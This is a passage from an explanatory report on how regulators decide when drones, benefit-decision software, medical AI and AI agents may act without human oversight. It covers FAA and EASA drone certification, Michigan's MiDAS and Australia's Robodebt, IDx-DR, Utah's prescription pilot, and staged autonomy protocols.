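Fifty drones that each fly eight hours a day would complete 3,000 hours in about a week, but 300,000 hours would take them two years. EASA accepts this approach only up to level III. UK CAA's *GM1 Article 11 Annex E. Functional test based (FTB) methoology*, the UK version of this approach, gives the hours for levels up to IV. It also lets an operator qualify for a higher level through hours flown in service. A company might start over areas with up to 500 people per square kilometre, fly 3,000 hours without losing control, and then get approval for areas with up to 5,000 under otherwise identical conditions.

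This is one of the clearest gates in use because it specifies the claim, the threshold and the confidence required. It also depends heavily on the safeguards. A drone that loses control once in 1,000 hours meets the limit of one death per million hours only if fewer than one loss of control in 1,000 kills someone. If the parachute doesn't work, the 3,000 hours are far too few to show that the drone meets that limit.

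The test also misses some kinds of failure because it counts losses of control. It would not count a drone that lowers a parcel onto a toddler while fully under control. The UK CAA warns that flight hours can't accurately test some systems, such as software, which need their own analysis. A faulty rule for handling cranes may go unnoticed for 3,000 hours if no crane appears. JARUS has also left collisions between two drones to a later edition, a significant omission for companies that plan to fly hundreds of drones from the same depot.

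### Reliability flights in the United States

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) offers small drones a simpler route to a type certificate, its approval of an aircraft's design. The applicant flies the complete drone until its record convinces the FAA, instead of analysing every part. *Establish Risk-Based Thresholds for Approvals Needed to Certify UAS for Safe Operation* (2022), by ASSURE, a university research group that works for the FAA, lists the conditions for using this route. The drone must stay below 400 feet, avoid open-air crowds and icing, and have no more than 25,000 foot-pounds (about 34,000 joules) of kinetic energy. One pilot can supervise at most 20 drones.

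Based on their weight and cruising speed, Wing's 15-pound Hummingbird has about 4,200 joules of kinetic energy and Amazon's 89-pound MK27-2 has about 19,000. Both are well under the limit but have roughly 85 and 400 times the pavement robot's energy. The energy limit determines which test an aircraft must pass, so even those under it are tested.

Federal Register's *Airworthiness Criteria* (2024) requires Wing to fly its Hummingbird drone across the drone's whole range of operating conditions, with a pilot of ordinary skill and as many drones per pilot as Wing plans to use. No flight can end in a crash, a loss of control, an escape from the permitted area or an emergency landing outside the agreed sites. Wing must also show what happens when the motors, the satellite navigation or the radio link fail. If the link drops, the drone must carry out a planned response by itself. This matters when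 one person watches 20 aircraft. In Axios' *What self-driving cars can learn from military drones* (2026), Cummings warns that communication delays or a stressed remote operator could lead to deaths.

After a failure, the FAA can reset the accumulated hours to zero, depending on how much the company has to redesign. An industry group objected that a drone which detects a fault and lands somewhere safe has behaved well. The FAA replied that these flights measure reliability, and that it tests the consequences of failures separately. That position is consistent, but the possible reset gives developers a reason to make a drone keep flying when it should land. An assessor could weaken this incentive by recording precautionary landings as their own category and limiting how often they can happen.

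The FAA has also declined to inspect how companies write their software. When EASA suggested requiring a structured development process for the MK27-2, the FAA replied in its *Airworthiness Criteria* (2022) that testing the whole system gives enough confidence for such a low-risk aircraft. This saves work, and flight tests can catch faults that a document review would miss. But the UK CAA's warning about software and Koopman's warning about uneventful test drives apply here too. Flight tests are more likely to reveal a motor that wears out than a decision rule that fails only in an unusual situation.

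In practice the route has been slow. ASSURE found that a process expected to take 90 days had taken years, and that after two and a half years only a few companies had reached the critical flight tests. The FAA changed its requirements during the process and had not published the detailed method. Matternet's M2 became the first non-military drone to get a type certificate, after a four-year evaluation (AVweb's *First Drone Earns FAA Type Certificate*). Matternet's *M3 Drone* still describes the company as the only drone delivery firm with a type certificate. Its competitors have had to use other permissions, such as exemptions.

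### Part 108 and flights beyond the pilot's sight

The FAA's proposed Part 108 would replace case-by-case exemptions with general rules for drones that fly beyond their pilot's sight. Flights would stay at or below 400 feet and start from access-controlled sites, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *New BVLOS Rule Proposes Comprehensive Pathway for Routine Operations*. Instead of getting a type certificate, manufacturers would declare that a drone meets accepted industry standards. The people supervising flights would not need a pilot's certificate, because the FAA expects the drones to fly mainly by themselves (DroneXL, 2025). If the human does less, there should be stronger evidence that the drone can fly safely, so a move from flight-test approval towards manufacturers' declarations deserves close scrutiny.

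The most disputed part of the FAA's proposed drone rule is who gives way. Drones would have priority over crewed aircraft by default. The exceptions are crewed aircraft that broadcast their position, those taking off or landing, and flights in busy controlled airspace or over the most densely populated areas (Ray, 2026, *FAA Invites Fresh Input On Expansive Drone Rule*). More than half of the original comments addressed this question, and the FAA reopened the consultation in January 2026 to gather more (AVweb, *FAA Reopens Part 108 Comment Period on BVLOS Rule*).

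The proposal is attractive because a drone can easily pick up a radio signal but has trouble spotting an aircraft that isn't transmitting with a small camera. But the priority rule, like a weight limit, would excuse the machine from showing an ability. It would also leave the job of avoiding a collision to a human who may be unable to do it. The Air Line Pilots Association told the FAA during the MK27-2's certification that pilots don't easily see most drones. A crop-spraying pilot without a transmitter would have to give way to a 15-pound drone that she might notice too late or not at all.

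The FAA published the proposal in August 2025 and must issue the final rule by December 7, 2026. The rule went to a White House office for regulatory review on July 10, according to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. A transport department official said in July that the final version would closely resemble the public one (FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules*). If the final version keeps the priority rule, the FAA could test it before relying on it by flying drones towards light aircraft at a safe vertical distance and recording how often and how early the pilots see them.

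## When may software decide about people without a human?

A wrongful refusal of a benefit or loan is harder to detect than a drone crash. It looks much like a correct refusal in the records, and the person refused may never find out that it was wrong. Because such errors may take years to surface, an authority has to know what a sound decision requires, and check that the software can meet those requirements, before it lets the software decide alone.

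### What a sound decision requires

The evidence has to be strong enough for the particular finding. Payment records may show that a claimant received too much money, but a finding of fraud also requires evidence that she meant to deceive the authority.

The software has to recognise exceptions. ACE inhibitors are common blood pressure drugs that many people take for years, and renewing the prescription is usually routine. But the drugs can harm an unborn baby, so a program that checked only the dose and the date of the last prescription could make a serious mistake if the patient had become pregnant.

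People also need reasons they can contest. Someone who is refused a loan because her "score was too low" has nothing to dispute. If the lender tells her that she missed three payments on a particular card, she can reply that the card belongs to someone else with the same name. The stated reason must also be the real one, and nobody should assume that it is when an AI model writes the explanation.

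Finally, the error rates should be similar across groups, such as men and women or employed and self-employed people. How far an authority can achieve this depends partly on how often what it is looking for occurs in each group.

### Why most people flagged for fraud may be innocent

Suppose 2% of benefit claims are fraudulent. A detector is 95% sensitive, meaning it flags 95% of the fraudulent claims, and 95% specific, meaning it leaves 95% of the honest ones alone. Of 10,000 claims, 200 are fraudulent, and the detector flags 190 of them. But it also flags 5% of the 9,800 honest claims, which is 490. The share of flagged claims that are honest is

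$$\frac{490}{190 + 490} \approx 72\%$$

An official who hears that the detector is "95% accurate" could easily assume that 95% of the people it flags are guilty. That would be true at the same sensitivity only if the detector flagged no more than 10 of the 9,800 honest claims, a specificity of 99.9%.

The detector is still useful for choosing which claims to investigate, since a flag raises the chance of fraud from 2% to 28%. The investigator then needs evidence that separates honest people from dishonest ones, and failure to answer a questionnaire is poor evidence of this kind. Suppose the authority sends one to all 680 flagged people, and 60% of the fraudsters and 50% of the honest claimants don't reply. That group contains 114 fraudsters and 245 honest people, so 68% of it is honest.

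The same arithmetic explains why some measures of fairness conflict. Suppose the detector is equally accurate in two districts, but 2% of claims are fraudulent in one and 8% in the other. In the first district 72% of the flagged claims are honest, and in the second only 38% are. In general,

$$f = s \cdot \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1-v}{v}$$

where *f* is the share of honest claims that the detector flags, *s* is its sensitivity, *p* is the share of claims that are fraudulent and *v* is the share of flags that are correct. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova set out this relation in 2017. If *p* differs between two groups, then *f*, *s* and *v* can't all be the same for both, unless the detector flags no honest claims at all.

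An authority therefore has to choose which of these to equalise. For accusations of fraud, *f* seems the most important, because it is the risk an honest person runs by making a claim. The authority should also be wary of its own figures for *p*, since a district may have more recorded fraud only because investigators have looked harder there.

### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a computer system called MiDAS to find claimants guilty of fraud. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan describes how it worked in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*. MiDAS looked for discrepancies between what claimants and employers had reported, and sent the claimant a questionnaire when it found one. Claimants had 10 days to reply online or 14 on paper. If they didn't reply in time, the system found that they had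 deliberately misled the agency. Certain multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even if the claimant indicated that she had not meant to give false information.

The agency then demanded the money back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and could take it from tax refunds and wages. It charged one claimant, Patti Jo Cahoo, $7,095 in overpaid benefits and a penalty of $28,380. She had not answered a questionnaire that the system posted to her online account ten months after her benefits ended.

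An early review found that 93% of MiDAS's fraud findings were wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) gives the count as 20,965 of 22,427 cases. But the review covered fewer than half of the 53,633 cases MiDAS had flagged.

Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final figures for the agency's review of 62,784 cases in which people had not appealed. The computer had decided 40,195 of them alone, and the agency reversed 85% of those fraud findings. The computer had passed the other 22,589 to an investigator, and the agency reversed 44% of those.

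In most of the reversed cases, MiDAS had correctly flagged people for receiving money they were not entitled to but wrongly flagged them for intentional fraud, a far more serious charge. According to the court, it had no programming to determine whether anyone had intended to mislead the agency.

Michigan had no check on whether MiDAS could do what was claimed for it. An assessor who asked how the system established intent would have found that it couldn't, whatever its error rate. Even a trial of 20 findings would have exposed the problem, because examiners who investigated them before the agency acted would probably have rejected about 17. The agency's consultants had suggested that the system should only recommend decisions, which an examiner would then review.

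Appeals did not make up for the lack of a check beforehand. Only 4,955 of the fraud cases from this period, about 7%, were resolved through appeals. Many claimants learned of the finding only after the deadline to appeal had passed.

The agency switched off the automatic findings in August 2015 and later began refunding more than $20.8 million. A separate $20 million settlement got final approval only in January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). State law now forbids fraud findings based solely on discrepancies a computer identified.

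### Australia's Robodebt

The Australian government made a similar mistake on a much larger scale with its Robodebt scheme. From about July 2015 to November 2019, it took people's income from tax records, spread it evenly over a period and compared the result with what they had reported each fortnight while on benefits. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) calls this "income averaging".

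Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the second half. She correctly reports no income in those 13 fortnights. Averaging spreads her earnings over all 26 fortnights of the year, so she appears to have earned A$1,000 a fortnight while on benefits and hidden it. The arithmetic is correct, but the average can't show whether she was overpaid, because her entitlement depended on what she earned in each fortnight.

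The government then claimed a debt from people who could not explain the discrepancy. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2023) notes that the letters didn't explain the basis of the debt, so recipients could hardly tell whether the amount was wrong. The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them.

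Better accuracy would not have made Robodebt lawful, because the government had no proper legal basis for debts that relied only on income averaging. The scheme should have had to pass a legal check before launch. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that every new policy proposal state whether it needs a change in the law and include any legal advice on the question. It also recommended giving people a clear way to have decisions reviewed and allowing independent experts to examine the rules and algorithms.

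The scheme also had no effective rule for responding when something went wrong. A tribunal repeatedly rejected income averaging as grounds for a debt, but the government kept using it. A gate could have required the government to suspend the scheme after the first such ruling until lawyers had resolved the question.

In June 2026 the Federal Court approved A$475 million in compensation, on top of about A$112 million from an earlier settlement. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the first new payments were due between October 2026 and March 2027, about seven years after the scheme ended. The judge also noted many documented cases of deaths connected to the debts. Refunds can't reverse that harm, so an authority shouldn't treat a decision about money as reversible just because it can pay the money back.

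Australia still has no general law on automated decisions. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reported that the government had asked the Attorney-General to lead work on one. In September, while the government was still consulting, an independent MP introduced her own bill, according to Kate Chaney's *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026).

### Eye screening with thresholds set in advance

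IDx-DR screens people with diabetes for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. It reads photographs taken in an ordinary clinic and identifies patients who should see a specialist, without a doctor checking the images first. Its makers had to show that it was accurate before clinics could use it.

The *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no history of diabetic retinopathy. Researchers compared the system's results with those of a specialist reading centre, which used more detailed images. Before the trial, they set thresholds of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity.

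The system reached 87.2% sensitivity and 90.7% specificity. The specificity result is convincing because the lower end of its 95% interval, 88.3%, is well above the threshold. The sensitivity interval runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true sensitivity could be slightly below 85%.

Here too, the share of false positives depends on the base rate. About 24% of the participants had the disease, so roughly a quarter of the patients the system refers don't have it. In a clinic where only 5% have it, about two thirds of the referrals would be unnecessary. An unnecessary referral is much easier to accept than a false accusation of fraud, since the patient only has an extra appointment with a specialist. The system also misses about one in eight people who have the disease, which is more serious, especially if a negative result persuades them to skip their next check.

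The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the system in April 2018. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* describes it as the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any medical specialty and says the manufacturer accepts liability by contract, which is unusual. The system is now called LumineticsCore, according to *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia*. A correct referral can save a patient's sight only if the patient sees the specialist, but the same review notes that most studies of AI eye screening measure accuracy and not what happens to patients.

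### Utah's prescription renewals

In January 2026 Utah announced a pilot in which an AI agent from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions. The pilot covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as diabetes and depression, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). The agent can't start a new treatment, change an existing one or renew controlled drugs.

The pilot has three phases. According to Healthesystems, doctors review renewals for the first 250 patients before the prescriptions go to a pharmacy, and renewals for the next 1,000 patients afterwards. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, in Becker's Hospital Review, instead reported that doctors would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, which would mean checking many more.

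In the first five months, the agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the rest to a doctor. The reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and considered 69% of the handovers appropriate, according to TechTarget. At those rates, doctors would disagree with about 65 renewals and 87 handovers in every 1,000 requests.

The 91% is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the disagreements were. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that there had been no serious safety incidents and that Doctronic had rated the disagreements as no more than minor to moderate risk. But Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes that the reviewing doctors work with Doctronic and that the sample was small. The state has begun an independent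 review.

The reviewed cases are enough to reveal common mistakes but not rare, serious ones. If none of the first 250 patients came to serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as one in 83, by the rule of three. If the next 1,000 patients also came to no serious harm, that limit would fall to about one in 400. Because the service might renew millions of prescriptions, the state would need to keep checking a sample long after doctors stopped reviewing every case. It should also set the rate of serious disagreement at which the pilot would return to an earlier phase.

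Utah's AI prescription pilot was still in its first phase in mid-2026, and a licensing board had asked the state to suspend it. Existing laws don't technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived its requirements and the FDA signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026). *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that by October the wider experiment included pilots with three other companies. The state should make each company pass its own review, because good results from one company's agent are weak evidence that another's will do well.

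### Rules in Canada, the United States and the EU

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to assess, before using a system, how much it could affect people. The department answers a questionnaire, and the score places the system at one of four impact levels.

| Level | Likely effect on people | Who may decide | Extra checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, and easily reversed | Software alone | No expert review required |
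| II | Moderate and short-term | Software alone | Expert review |
| III | High and hard to reverse | A human makes the final decision | Expert review and approval by the head of the department |
| IV | Very high and irreversible | A human makes the final decision | More extensive expert review and approval by the Treasury Board |

A refusal of housing support that could lead to an eviction would probably belong at Level III or above, so a caseworker would have to make the final decision. This is a sensible precaution when nobody can undo an error, but it would bar a program from deciding even if it had been shown to make far fewer mistakes than caseworkers. The department also fills in the questionnaire itself, and may underestimate the effects of a system it wants to use.

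American federal agencies follow a memorandum that the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It calls AI "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies have to test such a system before using it, assess its impact, monitor it, train the staff who operate it and give people a way to appeal. They had until April 2026 to comply or stop using the system, though an agency's chief AI officer can grant waivers. The memorandum doesn't bind state agencies or private lenders, so it would not have stopped MiDAS, which a state agency used. A separate law requires lenders to give specific reasons to people they refuse, or to tell them how to get those reasons.

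The EU's AI Act covers public authorities and private companies. Under the Act, systems that assess people's creditworthiness or their eligibility for essential public benefits are high-risk, with some exceptions. Providers of high-risk systems must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and state it in the instructions. The Act sets no minimum accuracy, so what counts as appropriate will depend on technical standards and regulators' judgement. Providers must also design each system so that a person can understand its limits, override it and stop it.

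These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2, 2027 at the latest for uses such as benefits and credit. An authority should check which date applies to it.

EU data protection law restricts decisions that software makes alone if they significantly affect someone. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A bank therefore can't avoid the rule just by having an employee approve whatever the score suggests.

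### Does human review work?

All these rules rely on human review to some extent, but people often fail to correct a machine's mistakes. In a 2023 experiment, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only about 20% of the time when it was wrong. The accuracy of the most experienced fell less, from 82% to 46%.

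But people don't always trust a machine more than a human. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with civil servants, and found that participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm's advice than the same advice from a human expert. This is somewhat reassuring, but a caseworker who follows bad advice from either source still makes a bad decision. In one experiment, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about the person concerned.

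Michigan's figures suggest that the procedure matters as much as the reviewer. The agency reversed 44% of the fraud findings in cases that had gone to an investigator, about half the rate for the computer alone, though the investigators may have received different kinds of cases. Staff who made fraud findings applied the same rules as MiDAS, so they could easily repeat its mistakes. Under the consultants' proposal for human review, an examiner who disagreed with the system would have needed a manager's approval, so a busy examiner would have found it easier to agree.

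Sometimes the human can't overrule the software. Since November 2025, Australian assessors have collected information about older people who need care, and a tool has used it to decide what level of funding each person qualifies for. iTnews reports that assessors can't overrule the tool, even when someone whose health has got worse receives a lower level of support. The health department had received 834 requests for internal review, and the Senate had passed a bill to let assessors overrule the tool.

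An authority can measure whether its reviewers catch mistakes by secretly adding claims with wrong recommendations to their work. Suppose a program wrongly recommends refusing support to 100 families. If reviewers catch 80% of these mistakes, 20 families wrongly lose their support, compared with 80 families if reviewers catch only 20%. The authority should also check how often reviewers overturn correct recommendations. To measure how much the recommendations influence caseworkers, it could have them decide a sample of claims before seeing what the program recommends.

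### Levels and certificates for software agents

Nobody can write a separate law for each task that a general-purpose software agent can do. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes five general levels of autonomy, based on the role the user keeps. The examples below apply them to the benefits program.

| Level | User's role | What a caseworker would do |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | Handle the claim and ask the agent for help with particular steps |
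| L2 | Collaborator | Share the work with the agent and take over any part of it |
| L3 | Consultant | Give advice while the agent plans and does most of the work |
| L4 | Approver | Approve important actions and resolve problems the agent can't |
| L5 | Observer | Watch the agent's activity log and switch it off in an emergency |

Feng, McDonald and Zhang suggest that an outside body could certify the highest level of autonomy an agent may have. The developer would submit the agent with an "autonomy case", evidence that the agent acts at the claimed level and no higher. The certifier would then run its own private tests. The developer would have to renew the certificate after giving the agent a new tool or moving it to a different environment.

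One proposal for finding the right level is to test the agent without help, then increase human involvement until it reaches a required success rate. Suppose an authority requires 95% of decisions to be right. An agent that gets 90% right alone and 96% right when a caseworker approves its important actions would count as L4.

This certificate would usefully show an authority how much the agent involves people, but not whether its decisions are good enough. An L3 agent that consults a caseworker at every stage could still be unfit to handle claims. The test result also depends on who helps the agent. An expert with plenty of time will correct more bad decisions than a caseworker with 200 claims to approve. Feng and colleagues list rubber-stamping as an unsolved problem at L4.

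Zheng and colleagues assess an agent's abilities before deciding how much autonomy to allow it. They keep ExxonMobil's data engineering agent under human supervision because a mistake could corrupt other data. A second system helps engineers who review about 20,000 oil field reports a year. It could carry out tasks under supervision, but they allow it only to give advice, because its conclusions are hard to check against an independent record and a badly chosen piece of equipment is hard to replace once it is down a well.

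By the same reasoning, one benefits program could have different permissions for different decisions. It might approve simple claims on its own but only recommend refusals, since a family can lose its home after a wrongful refusal. Wrongful approvals can also do harm, because Michigan and Robodebt both show how much damage an authority can do when it tries to recover money.

### A staged protocol that no agent has begun to pass

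*Trust Before Autonomy* (Angelidis, Evangelatos and colleagues, 2026) proposes checks for AI agents that map disasters from satellite images. Rescue teams may use these maps to decide where to go, so a wrong map presented with confidence can be worse than no map. The protocol has five stages, most of which would also work for software that decides benefit claims.

| Stage | Crisis mapping | A possible equivalent for benefits |
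|---|---|---|
| R1: Benchmark | Repeated test tasks, including some that the data can't answer | Repeated test claims, including some with vital documents missing |
| R2: Replay | Past disasters, compared with the maps that analysts delivered | Old claims, compared with carefully checked decisions |
| R3: Shadow | Live disasters, with nothing released | New claims, with caseworkers making the real decisions |
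| R4: Supervised | Maps go through normal quality control | Caseworkers check every decision before it is sent |
| R5: Conditional | The agent does only low-risk tasks alone, and loses permission if its performance drifts | The agent approves only simple claims alone, under the same condition |

No agent has formally passed R1. Some might be able to, but nobody has given them the whole test. To pass, an agent would need to succeed reliably when it repeats a task and decline tasks that the data can't answer. None of the twelve benchmark studies examined reports both. Only one repeated its runs, three included unanswerable tasks, and none measured calibration.

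Existing results suggest that many agents would struggle to abstain when they should. On one benchmark, the model that did best on solvable tasks, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 0.55 on them but correctly rejected only 17% of the unsolvable ones. A weaker model, o4-mini, rejected 90%. On another benchmark, letting Claude 4.5 Sonnet review its work and try again raised the share of questions it answered correctly from 40% to 64.5%. But it also answered more questions wrongly, and about 71% of the answers it gave were correct, the same as before. Newer models may do better, but an assessor should still test abstention separately.

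Angelidis and colleagues conclude that current evidence justifies using such agents only as assistants, at L1 or L2. That seems right for maps that guide rescuers, though the conclusion is about the published evidence, not what the best agents can do. The protocol also lets each emergency service set its own thresholds. This is reasonable because the harm from a missed flood or a slow map varies from place to place, but a service under pressure to save money could set the thresholds so low that almost any agent would pass.
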